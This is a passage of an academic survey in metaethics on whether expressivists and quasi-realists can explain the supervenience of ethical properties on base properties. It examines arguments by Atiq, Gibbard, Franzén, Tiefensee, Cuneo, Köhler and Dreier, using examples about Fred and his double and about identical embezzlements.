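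Meyers also rejects the appeal to usefulness, arguing that it doesn't let people take their own moral attitudes seriously enough. An auditor who condemned the second embezzlement only because consistency is convenient would indeed seem to overlook what the embezzler did to the clients. Meyers prefers a constructivist theory, on which right and wrong depend on the principles that people would consent to under ideal conditions. On this theory, ideally rational people would freely agree only to principles that treat like cases alike. A constructivist can say that they would reject a principle that favoured Fred for being Fred because everyone else would have reason to object. This explains why such a principle would be false, but it doesn't settle whether someone who accepted it would be confused about the meaning of "right".

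### Caring about Fred

Gibbard argues that because Nora cannot tell the two beaches apart, her plan cannot treat them differently. But they are still two beaches, and Atiq, who is an expressivist, bases a general objection on this fact. The objection applies to desires and preferences as well as to plans.

The objection depends on which properties belong in the base. Atiq calls a property *repeatable* if, necessarily, whenever one thing has it, some other thing could have it. Being red is repeatable. So is being a kicking of Fred, because there can be many such acts, and so is being the author of *Waverley*, because somebody other than Walter Scott could have written the book. Being Fred is not repeatable, because it belongs to one individual and could not belong to any other. Philosophers call such a property a haecceity.

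If the base included every haecceity, along with properties such as being Fred in the actual world, then only Fred himself could be like Fred in all base respects. Supervenience would then follow from the fact that Fred can't be both good and not good. Nobody thought it was that easy to explain, and Blackburn explicitly assumed some limit on the base to prevent this result. The usual thought experiments also involve two individuals, such as Fred and his exact duplicate Bob, rather than one man who is both good and not good.

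Atiq's last argument for the restriction uses David Lewis's view that no individual exists in more than one possible world. If Lewis was right and the base was unrestricted, even strong supervenience would be trivial. Non-naturalists have struggled to explain how ethical properties supervene, and a theory of identity unrelated to ethics would then solve their problem. We can exclude all these trivial explanations by requiring only that at least some distinct individuals can be alike in all base respects and must therefore be alike ethically, so the base need not consist entirely of repeatable properties.

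Atiq then argues roughly as follows:

1. If this principle is a conceptual truth, nobody can intelligibly judge that she ought to help Fred but not Bob while recognising that the two are alike in all base respects.
2. According to expressivists, to judge that one ought to do something is to be motivated to do it.
3. A person can, without any conceptual confusion, be motivated to help Fred but not Bob simply because Fred is Fred.
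4. So if expressivism is true, she can intelligibly make the judgement, and the principle is not a conceptual truth.

For the third step, Atiq needs someone who would favour Fred even if Bob stood in exactly the same relations to everybody. Ordinary partiality isn't enough. A mother who thinks she ought to save her own child first can agree that her exact double ought to save the double's child first, because each child has the repeatable property of being the rescuer's child. Someone who favours Fred in the way Atiq needs may be whimsical or unfair, but she is possible. Her desire can even lead to action in the normal way, if she happens to have a true belief about which man is in front of her. By contrast, if someone tried to form a single desire both to help Fred and not to help him on the same occasion, no action could satisfy it.

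The second step may seem too crude, because not every motivation is an ethical judgement. Someone can want to help Fred while thinking that she should not favour him. Expressivists therefore have to pick out a narrower class of attitudes anyway, and that class might exclude attitudes to Fred as such. Atiq examines three ways of picking it out.

The most promising explanation is that ethical judgements resemble intentions. I can want to win the lottery, but I can't intend to, because I don't expect to succeed. Similarly, a person who cannot tell Fred from Bob can hope to treat them differently but can't intend to, because she would succeed only by luck. So perhaps nobody can intend to treat the two men differently merely for being who they are. But we also make ethical judgements about people who are in no position to act on them. In one of Atiq's examples, Joe could cure cancer by turning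 a light switch on and off repeatedly, though he has no way of knowing this. Some philosophers say that Joe ought to do so. They may be wrong, but we understand them. They cannot be expressing an intention to flick the switch in Joe's situation, because nobody in that situation would expect it to cure anything.

Expressivists might answer that the judgement expresses what we would intend for Joe's situation if we knew what an ideal observer knows. Atiq calls this observer Hera, and she knows about the switch. But we can imagine that she also knows which man is Fred and which is Bob. If she does, she can intend to treat them differently, and we can express that intention too. An expressivist who lets Hera know about undetectable cures but not about undetectable identities needs to justify the distinction.

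Expressivists cannot explain supervenience just by stipulating that ethical judgements consist of desires that are indifferent to mere identity, which Atiq calls desires\*. Nobody can desire\* to favour Fred for being Fred, but this is true only by definition, in the same way that nobody can "max-desire" to do something that does not maximise happiness if max-desires are defined as desires to maximise happiness. The person who favours Fred has a state very like a desire\*, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference should decide whether her words make sense. More importantly, expressivists promised to derive supervenience from an independent understanding of ethical attitudes. If their only reason for choosing desires\* is that desires\* respect supervenience, they have not derived it, and they are no better off than a realist who stipulates that ethical concepts respect supervenience.

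The remaining explanation appeals to the function of ethical talk. Blackburn claims that we moralise in order to rank things by their natural properties, but he seems to assume, rather than show, that we could not also moralise in order to rank them by who or what they are. People can coordinate without ranking things only by their natural properties. As Atiq points out, two metaphysicians who share a fetish for the identities of things may wish to coordinate on that basis. Similarly, the members of a sect might all agree that one ought to obey Fred, and that nobody would have to obey a perfect double of him. Outsiders would find this bizarre, but they would understand what the members were urging one another to do.

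An expressivist could reply that we need ethical language mainly to talk with strangers about cases that have not yet come up, and that an attitude to Fred as such is useless for this. That would make the sect's judgements of little use to most people, but they could still be intelligible. Atiq allows that somebody may yet find a function that explains more, though the burden is on expressivists to find it. Until then, he recommends that they treat supervenience as an ordinary ethical truth, which would mean giving up one of the advantages that Blackburn and others have claimed for expressivism over realism.

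### From one world to all of them

Even if expressivists could explain why Nora must judge two actual rescues alike, they might not be able to explain why she must judge merely possible rescues the same way. Strandberg (2023), in *Realist dependence and irrealist butterflies*, tries to turn this into a dilemma, and first restates weak supervenience as a principle about a person's attitudes: Necessarily, if someone has a moral attitude M towards a thing, there is a set of base properties G such that she has M towards it because she believes it has G, and she has M towards anything else she believes has G. The strong version adds a second "necessarily" just before "she has M towards anything else".

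If expressivists choose the weak version, a person could disapprove of embezzlements with a certain base description in this world but not in another. It then seems mistaken to say that an embezzlement is wrong *because* it fits the description, since an act could fit it just as well and not be wrong. If they choose the strong version, they have to say what kind of necessity the second "necessarily" expresses. It can't plausibly express conceptual necessity, any more than it could in the ontological principle. But Strandberg doubts that it can express metaphysical necessity either, because metaphysical necessity connects properties or facts, and expressivists have only beliefs and attitudes to connect. Two people who believe that an act maximises happiness can surely differ in their attitudes to it.

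The dilemma depends on reading strong supervenience as a claim about which attitudes people would have in other worlds, and expressivists need not read it that way. Franzén starts from the familiar expressivist idea that we judge imagined cases with the attitudes we actually have. He compares our evaluations to a pair of glasses that we keep on when we look at other possible worlds. If things that are alike in base respects always look alike through the same glasses, nobody will ever find a world with a man just like St Francis in base respects but less good.

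To make this precise, Franzén borrows a framework that philosophers of language have developed for words like "tasty". It evaluates whether a sentence is true at a pair ⟨*w*, *g*⟩, rather than at a possible world *w* alone, where *g* is a taste that assigns a verdict to every flavour. "This wine is tasty" is true at ⟨*w*, *g*⟩ if and only if *g* assigns a favourable verdict to the wine's flavour in *w*. For ethical words, Franzén replaces tastes with "sensibilities", which also cover cruelty, beauty and goodness. He calls the resulting view non-factualism and intends it to be compatible with both expressivism and some forms of relativism.

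Suppose that a glass of wine is tasty at ⟨*w*, *g*⟩. When we like the taste of a wine, we like its flavour, a property that other glasses can share. So any other glass in *w* with exactly the same flavour is tasty too. This gives weak supervenience, and it holds for anyone who understands the word "tasty", whatever her taste. In this framework, "necessarily" shifts *w* to other possible worlds but keeps *g* fixed. A glass with the same flavour in any world *w′* is therefore tasty at ⟨*w′*, *g*⟩, which gives strong supervenience.

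The framework doesn't turn any particular theory of tastiness into a conceptual truth. If I like all and only those foods that taste of coriander, I can truly say that food is tasty if and only if it tastes of coriander, but I learnt this by eating, not by reflecting on the word "tasty". The example is an answer to Strandberg, who suspects that expressivists would have to explain metaphysical necessity by the meanings of words, and so make moral principles conceptual truths. On Franzén's account, the meaning of "necessarily" requires only that we keep our sensibility constant, and which principles count as necessary depends on what that sensibility is.

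Franzén believes that this is the only non-factualist account to aim explicitly at strong supervenience, though Gibbard's claim that plans cannot distinguish between any two *possible* situations seems to have the same consequence. Franzén's account has a clearer advantage over Gibbard's in being more general. Gibbard's argument concerns "ought", and there is no obvious way to extend it to the claim that two identical cocktails are both tasty or that two identical hotel rooms are both nice, whereas Franzén's account covers these cases easily. It is less clear that his account covers justification. Roberts mentions the similar principle that if one person is justified in believing something and another isn't, there must be some other difference between them. Showing that justification depends on a sensibility in the way that tastiness does would take a good deal of argument.

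The more serious problem is in the first stage. Liking a flavour is an attitude to a property, so it can't differ between two glasses with the same flavour. Love is different, because a woman who loved Fred might not love an exact duplicate of him. Moral approval usually resembles liking a flavour, in that we approve of people for being kind or honest. But if supervenience is to be a conceptual truth, it must be impossible for moral approval to resemble love, and Franzén doesn't argue for this. He grants that it is less clear which non-cognitive reaction corresponds to "morally good" than which corresponds to "tasty". Atiq's objection therefore applies here too. Franzén assumes a ban on distinguishing base-identical cases within one world and extends it to all worlds.

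### Inference and obviousness

Christine Tiefensee's explanation starts from inferentialism rather than from attitudes. Inferentialists think that a word gets its meaning from its role in inference. Her *Metasemantics for the Relaxed* compares moral with theoretical vocabulary. Physicists use words like "electron" to organise the moves they make from observation into language, whereas we use moral words to organise moves from language to action, such as "They are hurt, so I shall help them".

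According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her later paper "Neat and Tidy" applies this to supervenience. For an inferentialist, a conceptual truth is one that follows from the inferential roles of the words in it, and we understand those roles by what the words enable us to do. Ethical words enable us to systematise our moves from thought to action, that is, to mark certain moves as universally legitimate. If I accept the move from "They are hurt" to "I shall help them" as universally legitimate, I can't reject it in another case that is exactly the same. If I did, I wouldn't be systematising anything, and so wouldn't be using ethical words in their proper role.

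This improves on Blackburn's appeal to function because it makes the function part of what the words mean, so Zangwill and Sturgeon can't object that supervenience is merely useful. But "universally" may not exclude enough. The members of the sect accept the move from "This is Fred" to "I shall obey him" and consider it legitimate for everyone, everywhere. To rule it out, Tiefensee would have to show that a systematic set of moves may not mention individuals, just as Hare banned proper names from universal judgements. It is also doubtful whether expressivists can count her explanation in their favour, because she developed her theory of meaning for "relaxed" realists, who believe in objective moral truths but deny that these need metaphysical backing.

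A good explanation of supervenience should also explain how we come to know about it. Vilma Venesmaa takes up this question in "Explaining our Knowledge of Normative Supervenience" (2021). According to the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, she begins with analytic reductionists, who think that we can analyse ethical words in descriptive terms. Supervenience seems obvious to us, and we don't arrive at it by going through ethical properties one by one. This is a problem for reductionists, even though it might seem easy for them to explain why supervenience is a conceptual truth. Someone who has just learnt the word "naff" knows immediately that two identical hats are either both naff or both not, even if she cannot define the word. She does not need an analysis of each evaluative word to know this.

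Venesmaa argues that some of the resources other expressivists have used to explain supervenience are especially promising for explaining this knowledge. The idea is attractive, because speakers who don't know how to analyse "wrong" may still have an implicit grasp of what they are doing when they call something wrong. People can often see that something is true without seeing why, so it need not be far-fetched that those who have never heard of expressivism, or who reject it, know the principle for expressivist reasons. Atiq gives this answer to a similar worry, but he doubts whether our grasp of what we do when we moralise supports supervenience at all, unless we have already assumed that we never moralise about Fred as such.

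The requirement to judge identical cases alike could be obvious without being a conceptual truth, since a deep ethical conviction can be just as obvious. If we were all committed to treating people impartially, we could see that it is wrong to favour Fred over his double without working through cases one at a time. But impartiality between people can't explain why we can't call only one of two identical cocktails tasty, since cocktails can't be treated unfairly.

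## What separates undercutting a challenge from answering it?

Suppose Gibbard is right that nobody who believes two embezzlements are exactly alike can judge only one of them wrong. We might still wonder why it's impossible for only one of them to *be* wrong, because explaining what people judge need not explain what is so.

The difference is familiar outside ethics. Days are longer in summer because the Earth's axis is tilted, but people believe they are longer because they see the sun up late. A full explanation of the belief would not explain the length of the days. Explaining a belief can be enough when we deny what is believed. If a child asks why the moon shrinks as it rises, we can say that it doesn't and explain why it looks larger near the horizon. Early expressivists could treat ethical facts in this way, but quasi-realists can't, because they hold that embezzlement really is wrong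 and that we know it.

### Three ways to deal with a question

A school nurse reports that Tom is taller than his twin sister Ann, and a teacher asks what made him overtake her. The nurse might *answer* the question by saying that Tom grew quickly when he was fourteen. She might instead *undercut* it by replying that he has been taller since birth. Her report is still true, but there was no overtaking to explain. Or she might *relocate* the question by saying that it is a fair one but for the family doctor, since her job is only to measure the children.

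According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel say that a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. The teacher's question presupposes that Ann was once taller than Tom. Most theorists regard a reply that denies a presupposition as "corrective" and don't count it as a direct answer. If we ask whether there was a quorum at a meeting and someone tells us that the meeting never took place, they have corrected our question without saying whether there was a quorum.

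So we can test whether someone has undercut a demand for explanation by asking which presupposition of the question she rejects, and whether she can reject it while keeping the claim that prompted the question. The second condition matters because anyone can escape a question by withdrawing the claim. If the nurse rechecks her chart and finds that Ann is the taller twin, she no longer has to explain how Tom overtook Ann, but she has also withdrawn her report.

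A well-known example from science is the question Aristotle's followers asked about what keeps an arrow moving after it leaves the bow. Newtonians agree that the arrow keeps moving but reject the assumption that something must keep it moving. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani 2016) lists the "rejection" of requests for explanation among the traditional problems that Bas van Fraassen's theory of why-questions addresses.

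One can try to undercut a why-question by denying its presupposition that there is a reason why, but this is not always a respectable move. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, defends the principle that it counts against a theory if it treats a striking phenomenon within its scope as inexplicable. The Newtonians could deny that steady motion has a cause because they had a successful theory on which only changes of motion require a force. Someone who wants to undercut a question about ethics needs a comparable reason for thinking that no explanation is required.

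A reply can also undercut only part of a demand. Golub distinguishes dissolving a challenge from weakening it. Someone who weakens a challenge concedes that something needs explaining but denies that we should expect a particular kind of explanation. If the teacher asks which illness made Tom so tall, the nurse can deny that he has been ill, but his height still has an explanation.

### Thin and thick expressivism

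In *Can Expressivism Have It All?* (2020), Cuneo argues that expressivists neither undercut nor answer the questions that their talk of ethical facts invites. He starts from four "core data" that any satisfactory metaethical theory has to accommodate and explain. These are that moral judgements have the marks of descriptive beliefs, that they often move us to act, that we can make moral mistakes, and that some of our moral judgements are trustworthy, warranted or justified, and don't merely seem so. Cuneo intends these as neutral starting points that theorists of every kind have reason to accept.

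When asked whether there are moral facts, *thin* expressivists describe what people are doing when they say there are, rather than answering yes or no. In their view, the purpose of moral thought is not to represent moral reality, so we have too little reason to investigate that reality or our relation to it. Suppose Anna is justified in thinking it wrong to mock a man for his stammer. Thin expressivists can explain what we do when we call her judgement justified, but they don't explain what makes it justified. In effect, they replace one fact to be explained, that some moral judgements are trustworthy, with another, that people aptly say so.

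Expressivists might defend setting this datum aside by arguing that, if expressivism is true, "Anna's judgement is justified" is itself an ethical claim, and so not one for metaethics to explain. Cuneo objects that the data are supposed to test the theory, so expressivists can't use the theory to decide which data count. Expressivists also use the second datum, about motivation, against realists. If they may set aside a datum because of what their theory implies about it, it seems that realists may do the same.

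Thin expressivism also seems to fail the test for undercutting. The question of what makes Anna's judgement justified presupposes that it is justified, which no quasi-realist wants to deny. Thin expressivists do reject the assumption that her judgement represents a moral fact in some robust sense. But the question doesn't presuppose this, because it could have a true answer whether or not her judgement robustly represents a moral fact. Perhaps her judgement is justified because she has listened to people who stammer and understands how mockery affects them. Rejecting robust representation undercuts only the narrower question of how a moral fact produced an accurate representation of itself in Anna's mind.

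*Thick* expressivists say that there are moral facts, but they understand these facts in a minimalist way, as mere "shadows" of moral thought and talk. They accept a principle that Cuneo calls No Explanation: we should explain the core data by appealing to people's attitudes, not to moral facts or to our representing them. This position is difficult to hold, because anyone who says that facts of some kind exist invites questions about what those facts are like and how they bear on the data.

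A judgement that is true only by accident isn't trustworthy. For Anna's judgement to be trustworthy, she must stand in some suitable relation to the fact that mocking the man is wrong. If that fact doesn't help explain how she came to stand in this relation, her being right looks like a coincidence. Thick expressivists might reply that a natural fact links her judgement to the moral fact, since mockery humiliates people and Anna disapproves of it because she has noticed this. But they would still need to explain how she came to understand that humiliating people has anything to do with wrongness. If moral facts help explain this, No Explanation is false. If they don't, her being right about humiliation looks like a coincidence.

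Sharon Street has pressed a similar objection by suggesting that evolution may have skewed our moral judgements. Cuneo's objection instead relies only on two claims attributed to thick expressivists: that there are moral facts to which we must be suitably related, and that such facts cannot even partly explain how we come to be so related.

### Köhler's two challenges

Köhler replies that the dilemma conflates two challenges. The *descriptivists' challenge* is to show that ethical language and thought can share the features of ordinary descriptive language and thought even if expressivism is true. For example, expressivists must make sense of talk of ethical truth and error. Realists, subjectivists, constructivists and error theorists all press this challenge, since they all think that ethical language works like ordinary descriptive language. The *realists' challenge* is to show that our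 ethical practice is legitimate, meaning that some ethical judgements are objectively true and that we often know which ones are. An error theorist like Mackie could press the first challenge while believing that nobody can meet the second.

Conciliatory expressivists respond only to the first challenge, so they usually need to make realist-sounding claims intelligible but don't need to show that they are true. For example, they interpret "We can come to know whether giving to charity is required" as an ethical claim and explain what someone who makes it is doing. Whether we can come to know this is then a question for ethics. Claims like "Anna believes that Ben is a good person" are an exception. This claim describes Anna's state of mind, so expressivists have to show that such claims can be true of people.

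They stop there for a principled reason. Köhler thinks that expressivists' way of distinguishing ethical from descriptive judgements commits them to Hume's principle that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". A theory of what people do when they make ethical judgements is a theory of what is the case, so we can't derive from it whether anything is wrong. If "knows" and "justified" also work as Köhler suggests, we can't derive from it whether anyone has ethical knowledge either. Expressivists therefore need a first-order ethical view to meet the realists' challenge. Köhler reserves the name "quasi-realism" for this ethical view, although most philosophers use it for the whole programme.

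Conciliatory expressivism relocates the challenge to ethics, and Köhler explicitly denies that it undercuts any requirement to theorise about moral reality. Conciliatory expressivists think someone must explain both why some moral judgements are trustworthy and why people *call* them trustworthy, so they don't offer the second explanation as a substitute for the first. They leave the first to ethics, which they think is sharply separate from metaethics. Thin expressivists, by contrast, stay out of the matter because they think moral thought doesn't represent moral reality, so there is nothing to investigate.

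Köhler grants that we should expect metaethics to explain all the core data unless we have a reason to think otherwise. But sometimes we can find such a reason. If it turned out that only psychology could establish which moral judgements are trustworthy, psychologists would have to explain their reliability, and it would be wrong to rule that out from the start. Realists can't avoid explaining why moral judgements motivate us in the same way, because most realist theories don't imply that another field should explain motivation. This seems a fair reply to the charge of special pleading. However, it makes the case for moving the question of reliability out of metaethics only as strong as the case for reading "trustworthy" and "justified" as ethical words.

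Cuneo considers this interpretation in a note but does not pursue it, partly because it is contentious and nobody has developed it in enough detail. Cuneo also argues that, even if "Some moral judgements are trustworthy" expresses an attitude, explaining it would involve saying what makes it express that attitude, which brings us back to what people mean. This second reason is unconvincing. "The lecture was dull" may express boredom, and a philosopher of language may be able to explain how. But someone who asks why the lecture was dull is asking about the lecture, and an answer would be, for example, that the speaker read out forty slides.

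Köhler also rejects No Explanation as a rule for all the data. Expressivists exclude ethical facts from their explanation of what it is to make an ethical judgement, but they can appeal to those facts freely within ethics. They can say that torturing animals is wrong because inflicting pain is wrong. Minimalism allows this. If a bridge collapsed because it was unstable, we can say that the fact that it was unstable explains the collapse, though the words "the fact that" add nothing to the explanation. Talk of "shadows" is misleading if it suggests that eating meat is wrong because of something we think.

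This doesn't fully answer the question about Anna, because the wrongness of inflicting pain may explain why torture is wrong without explaining why anyone believes that it is. Köhler responds that understanding that torture is wrong requires a true belief formed in the right way, and that which ways are right is partly an ethical question. So ethical facts can help explain why someone's belief amounts to understanding. But that doesn't explain how she came to form beliefs in one of the right ways, which is where Cuneo sees a coincidence.

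Conciliatory expressivism may nevertheless lessen the worry that makes the realists' challenge seem urgent. If it is correct, denying that moral facts are independent of what we think amounts to saying something like "Cruelty would be fine if we all came to like it", which few people who doubt moral facts want to say. Similarly, someone who finds moral facts too strange to fit into the universe may be less troubled after learning that affirming them is only saying things like "Cruelty is wrong". Köhler compares this to Wittgenstein's idea of philosophy as therapy, and adds that it does not establish that the claims are true.

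### Does ethics have the answer?

How well this reply works depends on what ethics can explain. Köhler begins with the claim that there are moral facts, which he suggests we could treat as a huge disjunction: eating meat is wrong, or lying is wrong, or breaking promises is permissible, and so on. Since every part is a moral claim, the whole plausibly is too. The simplest way to defend it is to argue for one of its parts. Relocation works well here because ethicists make such arguments all the time.

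He also borrows an argument from Tiefensee that doesn't depend on any particular moral verdict. On one moral theory, some moral questions have correct answers, and on another, none do. It would be morally better if the first were true, because otherwise we would have no help with the moral conflicts we face. If a moral theory can't be true when another is morally better, then the second theory is false. Such reasoning would be wishful thinking in astronomy, though several philosophers have defended it in ethics. But on the second theory, the question of which theory is morally better has no correct answer either, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think that some moral questions have correct answers.

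The possibility of moral mistakes is harder to explain. Disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone is mistaken. Köhler's example is that he likes pumpkin and his son doesn't. He therefore turns to Blackburn's 1998 account. Blackburn admires things such as information, sensitivity and imagination, and thinks that lacking them often leads people to form bad opinions. It would be smug of him to assume that he never lacks them himself, so he has to admit that some of his own opinions may be mistaken. To explain trustworthiness, Köhler proposes that we start with some ethical judgements we accept, use them to work out which ways of forming judgements are reliable, and then correct our initial judgements accordingly.

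Quasi-realists should be allowed to take ethics for granted when they explain our reliability. Schechter points out, about the parallel demand on realists, that a request to explain our reliability is not a request to justify our moral beliefs, and that those who answer it may use moral claims. But arguments for our ethical beliefs may fail to explain why we are reliable. Golub observes that a first-order defence of our reliability doesn't answer someone who already assumes that we are reliable and asks *why*. Similarly, a teacher who checks a pupil's sums can establish that nine out of ten are right without finding out whether he can add or has copied from his neighbour.

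An explanation of why our judgements match the ethical facts must also cover where the judgements came from, which is a matter for psychology and history. Similarly, explaining why a printed tide table is accurate requires connecting an astronomer's explanation of the tides with the publisher's explanation of how the numbers got onto the page. Köhler describes the explanatory task as purely one for first-order normative inquiry. That is acceptable only if such inquiry can draw on facts from other subjects, as it does when a utilitarian asks how much farm animals suffer.

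Köhler admits that few self-described quasi-realists have carried out this project systematically. Ethicists rarely discuss how people come to know the answers to ethical questions, or whether those questions have determinate answers. He names Matthew Kramer as the major exception and credits T. M. Scanlon with some relevant suggestions. Quasi-realists may be right that ethicists should answer the more abstract parts of the realists' challenge, but referring those parts to ethics doesn't help much when so far hardly any ethicists are working on them.

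A related objection is that some metaphysical questions about ethics can't be turned into ethical questions. Köhler regards quasi-realism as on a par with Scanlon's view, which also treats the existence of normative facts as a normative matter. In *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, McPherson argues that Scanlon does not silence metaphysical questions about reasons but at best shifts their focus, because he still has to explain the contrast between the correct normative system and its rivals. Suppose a code of honour requires people to fight duels over insults. An ethicist will say the code is incorrect because it gets people killed over trifles, but a defender of the code may reply that the ethicist is only judging it by a rival standard.

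Expressivists can add that calling a standard correct expresses one's commitment to it. If so, someone who asks which standard is correct is asking which one to live by, and the ethicist's remark about trifles is a relevant answer. Some realists will insist that they are instead asking what singles out the correct standard apart from any ethical argument. Köhler holds that expressivists need only make sense of claims that are coherent in ordinary practice, not everything other metaethicists say. But if the realists' question is intelligible, expressivists can't treat it as an ethical question, because it explicitly excludes ethical arguments. They would have to undercut it by showing that nothing needs to single out a standard in that way. Some of Blackburn's remarks suggest the stronger view that realists have no coherent question to ask, but Cuneo knows of no argument for this.

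## Can quasi-realists explain supervenience itself?

In "Explaining the Quasi-Real" (2015), James Dreier raised a problem that would remain even if expressivists could explain why we have to judge identical cases alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, quasi-realists seem committed to ontological supervenience, which concerns ethical properties themselves and not just our judgements. They might be able to explain why the auditor can't condemn only one of two identical embezzlements, but not why it is impossible for only one of them to be wrong. If so, supervenience, which expressivists have long cited against realists, also counts against quasi-realists.

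Philosophers who think there are no ethical properties can say that, because nothing is right or wrong, no two acts differ in being right or wrong, and so none differ in this way without a base difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that supervenience concerns every possible act, so this explanation works only if it is impossible for anything to be right or wrong. If supervenience is a conceptual truth, the impossibility must be conceptual too, like that of a married bachelor. Quasi-realists can't offer any explanation of this kind, because they think that embezzlement is wrong.

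Blackburn once made a similar complaint about realists. In a passage quoted in *Expressivism, Anti-Archimedeanism and Supervenience* (Tiefensee, 2014), he objects that the realist only restricts what we can believe to be true. Even if our beliefs about naturally similar cases have to be consistent, he argued, this doesn't explain why the truth about those cases has to be consistent too. If this is a fair standard for realists, quasi-realists should meet it too.

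On the mixed reading of supervenience, it is a conceptual truth that some base property of a wrong act metaphysically necessitates its wrongness. Mendonça, in *Dreier on the supervenience argument against robust realism*, points out that any philosopher can look to our concepts to explain why this is a conceptual truth, whatever she thinks ethical properties are. It is harder to explain the metaphysical necessity itself, that is, why fitting the base description D guarantees that an act is wrong. Dreier thinks that non-naturalists can't explain this, because they can't analyse wrongness in base terms, reduce it to base properties or identify it with one. Quasi-realists usually reject such analyses too. They could identify wrongness with a base property, such as failing to maximise happiness, but on their view doing so would be stating an ethical theory.

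According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett develop Dreier's challenge further in a forthcoming paper, "Supervenience, Reliability, and the Explanatory Limitations of Conciliatory Expressivism". Conciliatory expressivism is an obvious target because its proponents can explain what someone does in asserting that ethical properties supervene, but don't see it as their task to explain why ethical properties supervene.

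### Is anything left to explain?

Gibbard seems to think that no further question remains. In a passage that Tiefensee quotes, he argues that everyone who plans is committed to supervenience, and invites his readers to accept it. He adds that we can't ask whether the principle is true apart from asking whether to live by it, and that "no possible way to live fails to satisfy it". Tiefensee reconstructs the reasoning with the help of Blackburn's account of what ethical judgements are for. In simplified form:

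1. Ethical judgements express endorsements, and their function is to help us reflect on and coordinate our decisions.
2. They can fulfil this function only if, whenever two acts are alike in base respects, we endorse both or reject both.
3. So anyone who takes part in ethical practice is necessarily committed to this pattern of endorsement.
4. To endorse an act is, roughly, to judge it permitted, and to reject it is to judge it forbidden. So anyone who takes part is necessarily committed to judging such acts alike.
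5. There is no difference between our being necessarily committed to judging such acts alike and its being true that they are alike ethically.
6. So it is true that they are alike ethically.

The first four steps are an explanation of why we judge alike, and they share its difficulties. Dreier's challenge concerns step 5, which would be false of many ordinary beliefs. Someone deliberating about a job offer may have to assume that she is free to accept or refuse it, but it doesn't follow that she is free. Expressivists can reply that her belief is about something other than her commitments, whereas the principle of supervenience merely states a commitment to a pattern of endorsement in the form of a proposition. On this view, asking whether the principle is true amounts to asking whether to endorse things in that pattern, which anyone who makes ethical judgements has already settled.

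Quasi-realists have to be careful here, because they normally insist that we could all be committed to something false. Tiefensee thinks supervenience differs from other ethical commitments because nobody can reject the pattern in step 3 and still make ethical judgements. Somebody who denies that it is good to help children flourish can still make them, so expressivists can leave that question to ethics. She concludes that expressivists can't remain neutral about whether supervenience is true, or claim to explain only our belief in it.

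Even if she is right, the argument gives us a reason to accept supervenience without explaining why it holds. Descartes noticed that nobody can coherently doubt their own existence. Each of us is committed to believing that we exist, and the belief is bound to be true, but neither fact explains why we exist, since an explanation would have to mention our parents.

Expressivists might answer that supervenience is more like the truth that bachelors are unmarried. Once we know what "bachelor" means, it would be odd to ask why bachelors themselves, as opposed to our thoughts about them, can't be married. But while being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, fitting D isn't part of what "wrong" means. The meaning of "wrong" may guarantee that *some* base property necessitates the wrongness of an embezzlement, but it doesn't explain the connection between that property and the wrongness.

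A better reply is that quasi-realists have no reason to expect a metaphysical account of this connection. The demand for one rests largely on Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. If wrongness is something in the world over and above everything in D, we should want to know what connects it to D. But quasi-realists think that to say an act has the property of being wrong is just to say that it is wrong, so they can deny that there are two distinct things to connect. This reply fails without Blackburn's contrast between robust representation and merely speaking of facts and properties. It also doesn't explain why the second embezzlement couldn't have been right, which someone can ask without any interest in metaphysics.

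Mendonça suggests that anti-realists should explain a different principle, which he gets by making two changes to strong supervenience. First, he reads its quantifiers substitutionally, so that "There is a property G that the act has" is true as long as putting some predicate in place of "G" gives a true sentence. Supervenience then relates two vocabularies instead of two families of properties. Second, he takes the inner "necessarily" to express a pragmatic necessity. If moral talk is to guide us, we can't describe things differently in moral terms when we describe them identically in natural terms. He contends that expressivists can explain this principle, whatever other problems they may have.

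Quasi-realists can probably accept the first change, since on their view talk of properties adds little to the use of predicates. But the second change replaces the principle with a claim about how we must talk if our talk is to be useful. Quasi-realists accept that claim, but they also accept that the second embezzlement could not have been right, and Dreier wants them to explain why.

### Can expressivists treat supervenience as an ethical claim?

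If supervenience is a claim within ethics, the argument for step 6 derives an ethical conclusion from a theory of what people do when they make ethical judgements. Expressivists accept Hume's principle that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is", so they would have to admit that their theory was an ethical position all along. Tiefensee constructs this objection on behalf of "anti-Archimedeans" such as Ronald Dworkin and Matthew Kramer, who deny that metaethicists can take a position outside ethics. The name alludes to Archimedes, who supposedly said that he could move the Earth if he had somewhere to stand.

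Gibbard's own distinction between what a plan permits and what is permitted shows the problem. An act is "N-permitted" if the lifeguard Nora's plan permits it. If plans can't distinguish between base-identical situations, then N-permissibility supervenes on base properties. But this is just a fact about Nora's plan, and people who think her plan dreadful can agree with it. Gibbard warns against confusing such facts with the claim that being *permitted* supervenes. On his view, someone who makes that claim makes a planning commitment of her own. So the argument seems to move from a description of planners to a commitment that planners share.

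Is the commitment an ethical one? Tiefensee considers the judgement that eating meat on 5 May 2013 is wrong simply because of the date. Blackburn's limit on the base excludes dates and places considered purely as such, so the limited principle contradicts this judgement. Anti-Archimedeans hold that a claim which contradicts an ethical judgement must itself be ethical. Expressivists could say that the judgement is unintelligible and so isn't an ethical judgement. But Hare observed of similar examples that such views surprise us because we understand them and can't see why anyone would hold them.

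Tiefensee grants that the judgement is ethical, but argues that it depends on supervenience. She compares it to the case of Shakespeare's Iago, who is attracted to evil because it is evil. Iago looks like a counterexample to the expressivist view that ethical judgements normally motivate people to pursue the good. But he couldn't think of anything as evil unless he lived among people who were motivated by such thoughts in the normal way, since otherwise the word "evil" would have no use. Similarly, the person who objects to eating meat on 5 May has taken the word "wrong" from a practice in which people respect supervenience. If nobody respected it, nobody would be guided by the word. Tiefensee concludes that supervenience is a conceptual presupposition of ethical judgements, so finding an ethical judgement that contradicts supervenience doesn't show that supervenience is itself ethical.

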